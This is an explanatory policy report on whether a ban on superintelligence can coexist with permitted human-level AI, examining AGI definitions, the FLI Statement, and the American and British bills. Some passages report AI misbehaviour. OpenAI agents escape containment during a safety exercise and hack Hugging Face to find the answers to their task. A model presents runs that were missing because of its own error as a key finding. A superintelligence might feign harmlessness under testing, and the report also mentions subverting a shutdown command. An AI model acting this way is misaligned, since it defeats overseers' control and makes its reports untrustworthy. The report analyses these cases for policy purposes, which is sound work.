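# Whether human-level AI can be permitted while superintelligence is prohibited

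## What the line separates and what holding it requires

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system roughly as capable as one person across most mental work. Superintelligence (ASI) means a general system far beyond human ability in almost every field. Some proposals would have governments permit human-level AI and prohibit superintelligence. The Statement on Superintelligence, a 2025 public appeal, calls for a ban on superintelligence. In this section, "the line" is the boundary between the permitted and the prohibited system, set by statute or treaty. Whether anyone could hold it depends on exactly where it lies and on how much separates a human-level system from a superintelligent one.

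### Human level is several levels

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, gives working definitions of both terms. It defines AGI as a system that performs at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and ASI as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Each group would consist of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably beat such groups and finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. The limit to 2010 technology prevents the experts from first building a superintelligence and then giving it the problem.

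That leaves a wide gap between the median person and a whole research field. Genewein and colleagues remark that a system that performed at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but never above it, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. No human is an expert in tax law, surgery and chip design at once. So a ban on "superintelligence" could begin at expert level or far above it, depending on who drafts it.

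An earlier paper from the same laboratory divides the range more finely. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, rank general systems by their performance on most cognitive tasks:

| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Emerging AGI | Equal to an unskilled human, or somewhat better |
| Competent AGI | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert AGI | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
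| Exceptional AGI | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Artificial superintelligence | Better than every human |

The percentiles count only adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared with that of literate, fluent English speakers. Genewein and colleagues equate their AGI with the Competent level, but the two match only loosely, because the median programmer writes far better code than the median adult, who writes none. Their superintelligence is also above the top row of the table, because it has to outperform large groups of experts, while the top row requires only outperforming each individual.

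Other definitions compare AI with different groups of people. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard. AI systems take the cognitive tests that psychologists give people, and the results are converted into a score, with 100% as AGI. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), expert surveys often ask about machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical human. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which Morris and colleagues match to their Exceptional level. The forecasters at AI Futures (2025) define superintelligence as AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A system could meet this definition of superintelligence but not Google DeepMind's.

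*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues, more radically, that "human-level" has no definite meaning. People differ by culture, schooling and access to tools, so the phrase lacks a reference point. Even one representative human would be a poor model of generality, because human competence is adapted to a narrow range of tasks. The paper concludes that the phrase is a sociological comparison and cannot ground a theory. This seems right about theories but less damaging to laws, because courts routinely apply such comparisons, as when they ask what a reasonable person would have done. A statute would still need to name a group of people and list the tasks, and nobody has settled the list. Morris and colleagues propose no benchmark and hesitate to say what share of one a system would have to pass.

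AI abilities also grow unevenly. Current models already exceed people in many respects, so Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks when it reaches the human median on most. A single superhuman skill therefore cannot mark the line, which has to depend on the breadth of a system's abilities as well as their level. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, outperforms the world's top scientists at that one task, but neither Google DeepMind paper counts it as superintelligence.

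### The computing power behind a system

Developers train a modern AI model by running an enormous number of calculations over data. Training compute is the total number of those calculations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one step of arithmetic. More training compute has tended to produce more capable models. Developers also have to plan for it, so an inspector can estimate it before the model exists.

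Inference compute, the computing power that runs the finished model, determines how many copies an operator can run and how fast they work. It also affects the quality of their answers, because many models do better when they reason at length before replying. Genewein and colleagues note that extra inference compute can take a model beyond the limits of its training, so its abilities are not entirely fixed when training ends.

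Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. If researchers find a method that reaches the same result with half the calculations, every data centre's effective compute doubles without any new chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, counting better chips, more spending and better algorithms. This is a problem for a fixed legal limit in FLOP, because the systems it permits get better as algorithms improve.

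### Why AI might not stay at human level

People have suspected since the early days of computing that machines would pass straight through the human level. In 1951 Alan Turing thought it probable that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012). The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in a 1959 lecture at IBM (quoted in Stafforini). He reasoned that once a machine was "good enough", people could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow.

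*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gives the version that later writers cite. A machine that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity would also surpass people at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine than any person could, its successor could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

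Good's 1965 argument cannot settle anything about a line drawn just above human level, because it assumes a machine that already surpasses everyone. The philosopher David Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) distinguishes three levels of AI. The first is at least as intelligent as an average human, the second is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and the third is superintelligence, which might be as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Good's reasoning supports the move from the second level to the third. The move from the first to the second needs a separate argument, and it is the move the line would have to block. Good's 1959 wording is more troubling for such a line, because it requires a machine that is good enough at designing machines, and a system could have that talent while lagging behind the median adult at much else.

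Chalmers also distinguishes intelligence from speed, which can compound even if no machine becomes more intelligent. If AI designers need two years of their own thinking time to produce successors that think twice as fast, the first generation takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds four, so in theory an unlimited number of generations fits into four years. Chalmers grants that physics rules out an infinite series. The more important weakness is the assumption that each doubling takes no more thought than the one before. If the difficulty of finding improvements grows fast enough, the process slows down.

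Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. He was wrong about the date, but that is not evidence about what would happen once such a machine existed, because none has existed yet.

Chalmers argues that human-level AI will lead to superintelligence "absent defeaters", which include disaster, lack of interest and "active prevention". A prohibition is active prevention, so someone can accept every step of his argument and still believe that a ban would work. The argument explains why human-level AI would tend to lead to superintelligence, but leaves open whether a government could prevent it.

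People could also get past human level without any machine designing a cleverer one. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance across many general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system", as Leo and Pablo put it in *Collective superintelligence*. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks in a qualitatively better way; the usual analogy is the difference between people and other animals.

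A law could try to name quality superintelligence, because it would be a new kind of system. Speed and collective superintelligence are harder to legislate about, because an operator might assemble either one from lawful human-level AI. Computer components run about ten million times faster than neurons, by the reading guide's figures, and anyone who holds a digital mind can copy it, so the operator might need only more inference compute. Under Genewein and colleagues' definition, a single ASI may consist of millions of instances working in parallel. A statute would have to state whether "a system" means one copy or everything one operator runs at once. Bostrom adds that each form could eventually produce the others. For example, a large or fast enough team of human-level researchers could set about designing a quality superintelligence.

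It is uncertain how much many copies of an AI would achieve together. In the forum discussion under the reading guide, PhilGoetz reports counting significant advances in four lists and finding that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists soared. Other commenters reply that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. These counts are too informal to establish whether the decline came from adding scientists or from running out of easy discoveries, but in either case a million copies would accomplish far less than a million times what one copy does. They might still accomplish enough to matter, since AI copies can share memories directly and scientists cannot. Genewein and colleagues treat the returns from larger groups of AI agents as an open research question.

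### Three ways to write the prohibition

A legislature could forbid AI systems based on **what they can do**. Such a law sets a capability ceiling, an agreed maximum level of ability for permitted systems, and directly targets what people fear. To avoid the vagueness of "human-level", the physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes the heaviest obligations for AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence, and lighter ones for AI that lacks one or more of these properties.

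The problem with a ceiling is testing. Morris and colleagues observe that to show a system falls below a given level, an examiner only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. That rule is sensible for research but risky for regulation, because a developer could leave a few such gaps in place and declare the system legal. Examiners also test a system after someone has built it, when a prohibited system would already exist and a copy may be in the wrong hands.

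The law could instead limit **the computing power** that developers use. Aguirre proposes hard caps on both training and operation, so that AI becomes neither too powerful nor too fast. A cap on training alone would not limit how fast systems run or how many run at once. Inspectors can measure computing power more easily than intelligence, and only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. But computing power is only a proxy for ability. Better algorithms increase the effective compute that developers get from the same hardware, so the legislature would have to keep lowering the cap to keep the same system out of reach. A cap would also restrict large projects that pose no danger.

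Finally, the law could forbid **an activity**, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. Good argued that an intelligence explosion would come from machines designing better machines, and this ban would target that step. Hospitals and law firms could still use human-level AI. But it is hard to define where AI research begins. Genewein and colleagues count AI producing or selecting training data for the next model as a form of recursive improvement, and they think this is plausibly happening already. The ban also would not limit how capable AI could become, since human researchers with larger data centres could still develop superintelligence, only more slowly.

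A single law can usefully combine all three. Computing caps are the easiest to check, capability tests can catch capable systems that stay under a cap by using efficient algorithms, and a ban on self-improvement gives both measures more time to work.

### Four tests

Any version of the prohibition has to survive the same four questions.

The line has to be defined in advance, because a developer about to spend billions on a training run needs to know whether the result will be legal, and so does the official who might stop it. The definition must specify whom the system is compared with, on which tasks, and how copies of it are treated, or else use a numerical proxy for these.

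Whether a crossing can be seen in time depends on how much time passes between the first sign of a violation and the point when nobody can reverse it. To be cautious, Chalmers took "soon after" to mean within decades, though he thought "within years" would also be reasonable. Yearly inspections might be enough if the interval is decades, but they would be useless if it is weeks.

A ban on superintelligence has to be enforceable against those who would gain by breaking it. The companies and states best able to build superintelligence also expect the most from it. Aguirre describes governments that regard AGI as a possible military revolution and fear that a rival will get there first. They would still have that fear if the ban applied only to those who accepted it.

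Some failures of a ban on superintelligence would leave the world about where it would have been without one, but others could leave it worse off. If chips accumulate and permitted systems improve while the line holds, whoever breaks it will start with more computing power and closer to superintelligence.

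## Bans proposed in 2025 and 2026: the Statement on Superintelligence and the Sanders–Casar bill

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The one-sentence statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and once the idea has "strong public buy-in". A short preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This threshold is lower than Google DeepMind's, which requires a system to outperform large groups of experts, but it is still far above the ability of one capable person.

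The first signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex also signed. So did Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, who was Donald Trump's chief strategist. More than 100,000 people have since signed.

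In March 2023 the same institute had asked laboratories to pause training of anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for six months. None of the leading laboratories did. The 2025 text names no model or amount of computing power. It targets only superintelligence because, according to its preamble, AI tools may bring great gains in health and prosperity, while the danger comes from companies that openly aim to build superintelligence within a decade. The feared harms range from economic obsolescence and loss of freedom and control to human extinction. The organisers also wanted people who opposed a rush to superintelligence to see how many others did too. The narrow target probably helped attract more signatories, since Rice and Bannon, for example, would have struggled to agree on rules for chatbots.

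The Statement does not mention AGI. Read literally, it would let a company build a system that equaled the best human expert in every field, or one that far surpassed everybody in half of them, and sell it to anyone. However, the text does not settle when "development" begins. A laboratory that announces superintelligence as its goal is arguably developing it from the first day, whatever its current model can do.

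The conditions for lifting the ban are demanding. Scientists would have to agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, which depends on how developers behave as well as on whether a safe method exists. There would also have to be "strong" public buy-in. No particular body would judge whether either condition had been met. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the institute released with the Statement, 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or none ever, and 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. The organisers therefore had some evidence that buy-in was missing, but they did not say how much would count as "strong". Russell described the proposal as more a demand for adequate safety measures than a ban.

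Legislators soon had to face the questions the Statement left open. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, cited the Statement in the findings of his March 2026 bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. His next bill targeted superintelligence directly.

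### What the Sanders–Casar bill counts as superintelligence

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. In the announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, they promised a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on other advanced AI. Sanders pointed to a recent incident, recounted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment.

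The bill's definition of superintelligence may be a larger departure from the Statement than the permanence of its ban. Sanders and Casar's published summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system with abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or one that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. This wording leaves no gap between human-level AI and superintelligence where the law could draw a line. "Match" covers AGI under any of the usual definitions, and "a broad range" is less than "most", so a system could fall short of AGI and still be illegal.

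The bill sets a higher bar than "match or exceed". Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that it covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The Associated Press, which received the bill first, also described a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability, in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'’* (2026). A statement from Sanders's office, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, uses the phrase "surpass human intelligence". The "match or exceed" version was circulating on social media by 3 September, before the sponsors had released the full text, so they probably raised the bar during drafting.

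Whether the change from "match" to "exceed" permits human-level AI depends on which humans the AI is compared with, and neither version, as published or reported, specifies this. If the comparison is with the median adult, a system slightly better than AGI as Google DeepMind defines it would be an illegal superintelligence. If the comparison is with the best expert in each field, developers could lawfully build much more capable systems.

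The bill also counts a system as superintelligence, regardless of how its abilities compare with those of humans, if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. According to the sponsors' summary, this includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

### The precursor traits

The bill's provision on "superintelligence precursor characteristics" matters more for human-level AI than either definition. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen's article in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the provision. The bill lists six characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence and bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of them. Deployment includes use inside the company that built the system.

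The list begins with the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and it also includes hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

Human-level AI seems unlikely to avoid all of these. An ordinary adult can deceive people, and many copies of a system that could do a competent AI engineer's job could greatly accelerate AI research. So even if a court read "exceed" as generously as possible and held that expert-level AI was not superintelligence, the Sanders–Casar bill would still ban it as a precursor. The bill's practical limit is somewhere below human level, although it is often described as a ban on superintelligence.

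Reason goes further and argues that the bill's limit is below the level of AI already on sale. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both abilities, one in nearly the same words. The article notes that people can dispute how much acceleration is "great", but that "automate" has no such qualifier. The bill would therefore outlaw current models if the sponsors have described them correctly.

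This is a fair reading of the text, but less conclusive than it looks. A press release is advocacy, and a court would make its own finding about what a model can do. The bill refers to automating "the process" of AI research, which could mean the whole process rather than a few steps. Whether the models of late 2026 meet that description is a separate and close question. The sponsors might also accept the conclusion, since they want to stop the most advanced work anyway, but it would be hard to reconcile with what they have told the public. Casar assured reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and expressed hope for medical breakthroughs, yet a general model good enough to produce one would very likely have one of the listed traits.

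Schlangen also objects that the bill punishes people for what a system could do, not for harm it has done. That is true, and it is unusual for software, but governments already punish people for possessing explosives or nerve agents they have not used. The objection is stronger when combined with the breadth of the traits, because the offence covers possession and the criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations.

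### The pause, the department and the penalties

The bill would also pause work on advanced AI immediately. Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines an advanced system as one trained on 10²⁵ or more operations. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would perform that many in about a month. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at around twice that total, so every leading developer's next model would fall under the pause.

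The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president who disliked the law and never staffed the department would therefore leave the pause in force, though presumably neither side intends this. Once the department was running, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from it. Companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release.

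The Sanders–Casar bill would give the department a seat in the cabinet and a board of independent experts. Its officials would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence that is found. They would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence worldwide. Individuals who violated or tried to evade the prohibitions could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution.

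The bill combines a ceiling on capability, a limit on computing power and something close to a ban on self-improvement. A developer must meet all three, and for a human-level system the strictest is the list of precursor traits.

Some people inside the industry want a ban. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill because he thought superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company, expected an existential catastrophe on the present path. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

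The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of AI companies, opposed the bill on the day it was announced. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, even one lasting years, and he has wanted a federal AI agency since 2023. But he rejects a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI. He argues that it would guarantee that the United States fell behind, and that the proposal is naive about how hard it is to benchmark AI against people. He prefers wording from Anthony Aguirre that would let developers build systems of greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy once they can show a capable independent authority, with high assurance, that they have enough alignment, control and oversight.

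Like the Statement, Aguirre's version would lift the prohibition once somebody meets a condition. Marcus is right that this gives companies a reason to work on safety, which a permanent ban does not. It also puts enormous pressure on whoever decides whether the evidence is good enough. The Act's ban is less permanent than it seems, because a later Congress could repeal it. The objection that the United States would be acting alone is harder to answer. The bill directs the government to seek treaties and use export controls, but American companies would have to stop on the first day whether or not anybody else did. Casar acknowledged that people in the tech industry and elsewhere had raised this objection.

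The bill has little chance in the present Congress, which Republicans control. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and on 29 September he ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" in their own usage. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. But a ban that relied on the ordinary meaning of "superintelligence" would be hard to apply when the government uses the word for all AI.

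### The British bill

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026), published by TIME on 8 September, reported that British lawmakers were also attempting a ban. That day Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to Parliament. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the bill with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, and its *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents the bill as a first step towards an international agreement. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, Sobel told MPs that a superintelligence on British soil would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". Private member's bills like this one rarely become law without government help. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers will not support the bill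 but are exploring narrower measures on national security.

The bill's wording deserves more attention than its chances of passing, because it avoids the phrase "human-level". ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom by being able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Under this definition, a machine that reasoned better than every living mathematician would be lawful if it posed no such threat, while a hacking program with no general intelligence might be unlawful. Sobel has also backed ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* on emergency shutdown powers, which similarly defines superintelligence by its capacity to compromise national security, escape human oversight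 and upset international stability.

The bill then regulates three kinds of precursor. One kind, resources, consists of inputs that officials can quantify and developers cannot do without. Computing power must be included. Suppliers designated by the government would have to keep a register of who receives it, how much they receive and, as far as the suppliers know, for what purpose.

In the bill, skills are abilities that indicate a system is getting close to superintelligence. The bill names four: attacking computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. Each counts only if the system can do it without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against "material improvements" in these skills, for instance by filtering the training data and not rewarding the behaviour during training.

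Accelerants are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely, and the bill names automated AI research and development as one. Deliberately pursuing an accelerant would be a crime in itself, with the same penalties as building a superintelligence: up to life in prison for an individual and, for a company, a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court would also have to order that the trained model and the equipment used in the offence be forfeited and, as a rule, destroyed. Inspectors could enter business premises and test systems, and ministers could order a developer to stop for up to six months at a time, even if it had broken no law.

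None of this prohibits human-level AI by name, but the rules on skills come close to doing so. They set no fixed limit on a system's abilities. Instead, an improvement is "material" if a qualified expert would call it a meaningful increase in that skill, so each new model is judged against its predecessors. General models tend to improve at many things together. A developer whose next model was better at writing software would have to prevent it from getting better at breaking software, and a model that could run a small business unaided would also be able to acquire money. Perhaps careful training could separate these abilities. If it could not, the British bill would halt general AI at roughly the level it had reached when the bill became law.

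### Banning an outcome, and banning something that does not exist

The British definition, and the part of the American one about disempowering humanity, depend on what a system could do to a state or to humanity. This is a weakness because the most convincing proof that an AI can overpower the police and the army is that it has done so, and by then there may be no courts to enforce the ban.

The sponsors can reply that the wording covers what a system *can* do, whether or not it has done it. Examiners could test a copy in a sealed environment. That helps with hacking, where a simulated network resembles a real one, but nobody can realistically simulate the overthrow of the British state. A machine capable of subverting the intelligence services might well also be able to appear harmless in a test, so a reassuring result would be least reliable for the most dangerous systems.

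A better reply is that the offence can attach to the developer's conduct, as it does in the British bill. The bill would make it a crime to act with reckless disregard for the risk of developing a superintelligence, and it would presume a substantial risk wherever someone's work has produced a material improvement in a precursor skill. The prosecutor would still have to show that the developer had failed to give the risk due consideration, or had gone ahead when a reasonable person would not, but no superintelligence need exist for a conviction. Enforcement would therefore rely on the precursor skills, and the definition by outcome would explain the law's purpose.

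Critics also object that legislators cannot sensibly ban something that does not exist. The virologist Angela Rasmussen, in a post that Marcus quotes, wrote that "we should ban banning things based on hypothetical risks" and deal with real ones. This objection is partly about priorities, and a legislature could meet that part by addressing both kinds of risk. The other part is that no one has seen a superintelligence, so a legislature may describe it wrongly and forbid too much or too little.

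Britain has precedents for banning something nobody has yet done. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, a peer cited Baroness Harding's example of the Warnock committee, which advised the British government on embryo research (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In 1984 the committee proposed a ban on keeping human embryos alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days, which no laboratory could then do. Parliament made the limit law in 1990, and researchers did not approach it until 2016. Parliament also banned human reproductive cloning in 2001, when nobody had cloned a human being.

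These cases show that a law can precede the technology. In both, legislators could say exactly what they were forbidding before anyone could do it. The 14-day limit was easy to measure, and the cloning law named a specific act, placing in a woman an embryo created otherwise than by fertilisation. With superintelligence, legislators know roughly what they fear but have no comparably exact definition of what to forbid.

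### Precursors as fissile material

Supporters of a ban often compare superintelligence to nuclear weapons. In a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, a former defence secretary called it a threat on the scale of nuclear war. For someone drafting a ban, the useful part of the comparison is that nuclear inspectors track the materials used to make bombs instead of waiting for a bomb to be built.

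Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their stocks of uranium and plutonium. The Agency defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount needed for a bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Its inspectors compare a state's records with what they measure on site. If unirradiated material that could go almost directly into a weapon is missing, they aim to find out within about a month.

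Permitted uranium can be quite close to the forbidden kind. Most power reactors run on fuel that is 3 to 5% uranium-235, while a weapon typically needs about 90%, but more than half the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is done by the time it reaches reactor grade. Inspectors can still enforce a limit because they can measure enrichment precisely, and because further enrichment takes large plants and some time. This suggests that a ban on superintelligence could still work if human-level AI were permitted and close to it, provided officials can tell how close a developer is and have time to respond.

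Computing power fits this model fairly well, because inspectors can count chips. But better algorithms steadily reduce the number of chips a given system needs, and the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall that quickly.

A ban on precursors suits skills less well than it suits enriched uranium. Inspectors cannot weigh a system's ability to deceive, and two competent examiners could disagree about whether it has increased. Once a model has a skill, anyone with the file can copy it at almost no cost. Skills can also emerge from general training without developers intending them. Few people outside the nuclear industry need enriched uranium, but the skills on the American and British lists overlap heavily with what customers pay for, including programming, persuasion and scientific design, so banning them would remove much of the value of human-level AI.

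Automated AI research may be the most promising candidate on either list, because it is more closely tied to superintelligence than deception or hacking is and has fewer other uses. In November 2026 Casar began to argue for banning it separately. He posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, and on the podcast *Machine Gods* he described a "skinny bill" that might attract Republican votes in the new Congress. He described the ban as temporary, lasting until the situation was under better control, which makes it closer to the Statement's conditional ban than to the permanent one in the Sanders–Casar bill.

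Such a law would need to define what it bans. When asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the bill he had already introduced. Reason found that this bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it. If the skinny bill reused the existing language on precursors, it would forbid systems with the capacity to automate AI research, so a capable general model would be illegal even if it were used only to read X-rays. To keep human-level AI available, the bill would have to forbid using AI to automate AI research, rather than forbid systems capable of it.

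ControlAI's draft defines automated AI research as the goal of having AI systems do, to a substantial extent and with "material autonomy", work such as choosing hypotheses, designing and training models, generating training data or improving specialised chips. A system has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the aims or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. The draft would let an engineer use AI to write code for an experiment she designed, but a laboratory that left thousands of agents to plan and run experiments overnight would be committing a crime.

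The exception for human approval is also likely to let laboratories evade the definition. A laboratory could have its agents propose the entire research programme and employ someone to approve each stage, and the text does not require that person to understand the proposals or ever reject one. Reviewers would slow the work somewhat, and how much would depend on what counts as a stage. To check whether the approval was genuine, an inspector would have to examine how people in the laboratory made decisions, which is much harder than counting chips.

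## Where the AI systems of late 2026 fall

The Sanders–Casar bill compares AI systems with people, and so do most definitions of AGI. Well-informed people do not yet agree on whether the best existing models have reached human level, though they should be able to if the term marks a usable boundary. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the newsletter Latent Space reported that "Greg", presumably the company's president Greg Brockman, was saying AGI had arrived. In November Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about using AI, called Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI" (Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). A jagged system is far better than people at some tasks but worse at others that look easier.

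### Proofs that had defeated everyone

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from a standard estimate. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a solution. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean than people had ever written. A day later, independent mathematicians used several proof-checkers to confirm that every step was valid.

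Genewein and colleagues list earlier results, including a proof that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. They also list candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems must take to solve, and a proposed proof, written in Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the limits of quantum computers. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026) that OpenAI's refutation of the hypothesis came with a machine-checked proof. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, a set of research-level problems, according to OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*.

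Mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, so Claude's contribution to the proof is superhuman by any ordinary standard. But mathematicians also expect a colleague who proves a theorem to explain why it is true, and nobody can yet do that for the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge tried to produce a version of the proof that people could read, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

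It is also hard to say how much of the achievement was the AI's. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Anthropic reported that a Claude model found the core of its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis with no human input, so human guidance cannot explain all of the recent results. A statute would still have to state whether an AI system's ability means what it can do alone or what it can do with an expert's guidance.

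### A research group's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, tested whether leading models could do its employees' jobs. The first round, in October 2026, had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each of six models got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new hire (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had one attempt at each task, without help.

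Staff then graded the results by hand against a list of requirements they would apply to an employee's work. A model's score is the share of those requirements it met, and 100% means that Epoch could safely hand the task over to it. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this score does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because the requirements they met may have been the easier ones. Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision.

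The newer models did no better at meeting the full standard. Hong (2026) reported on 17 November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that none of six models met it on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie at the top of Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

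A careful junior researcher would probably catch mistakes like these. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, even after seeing many examples of Epoch's graphics.

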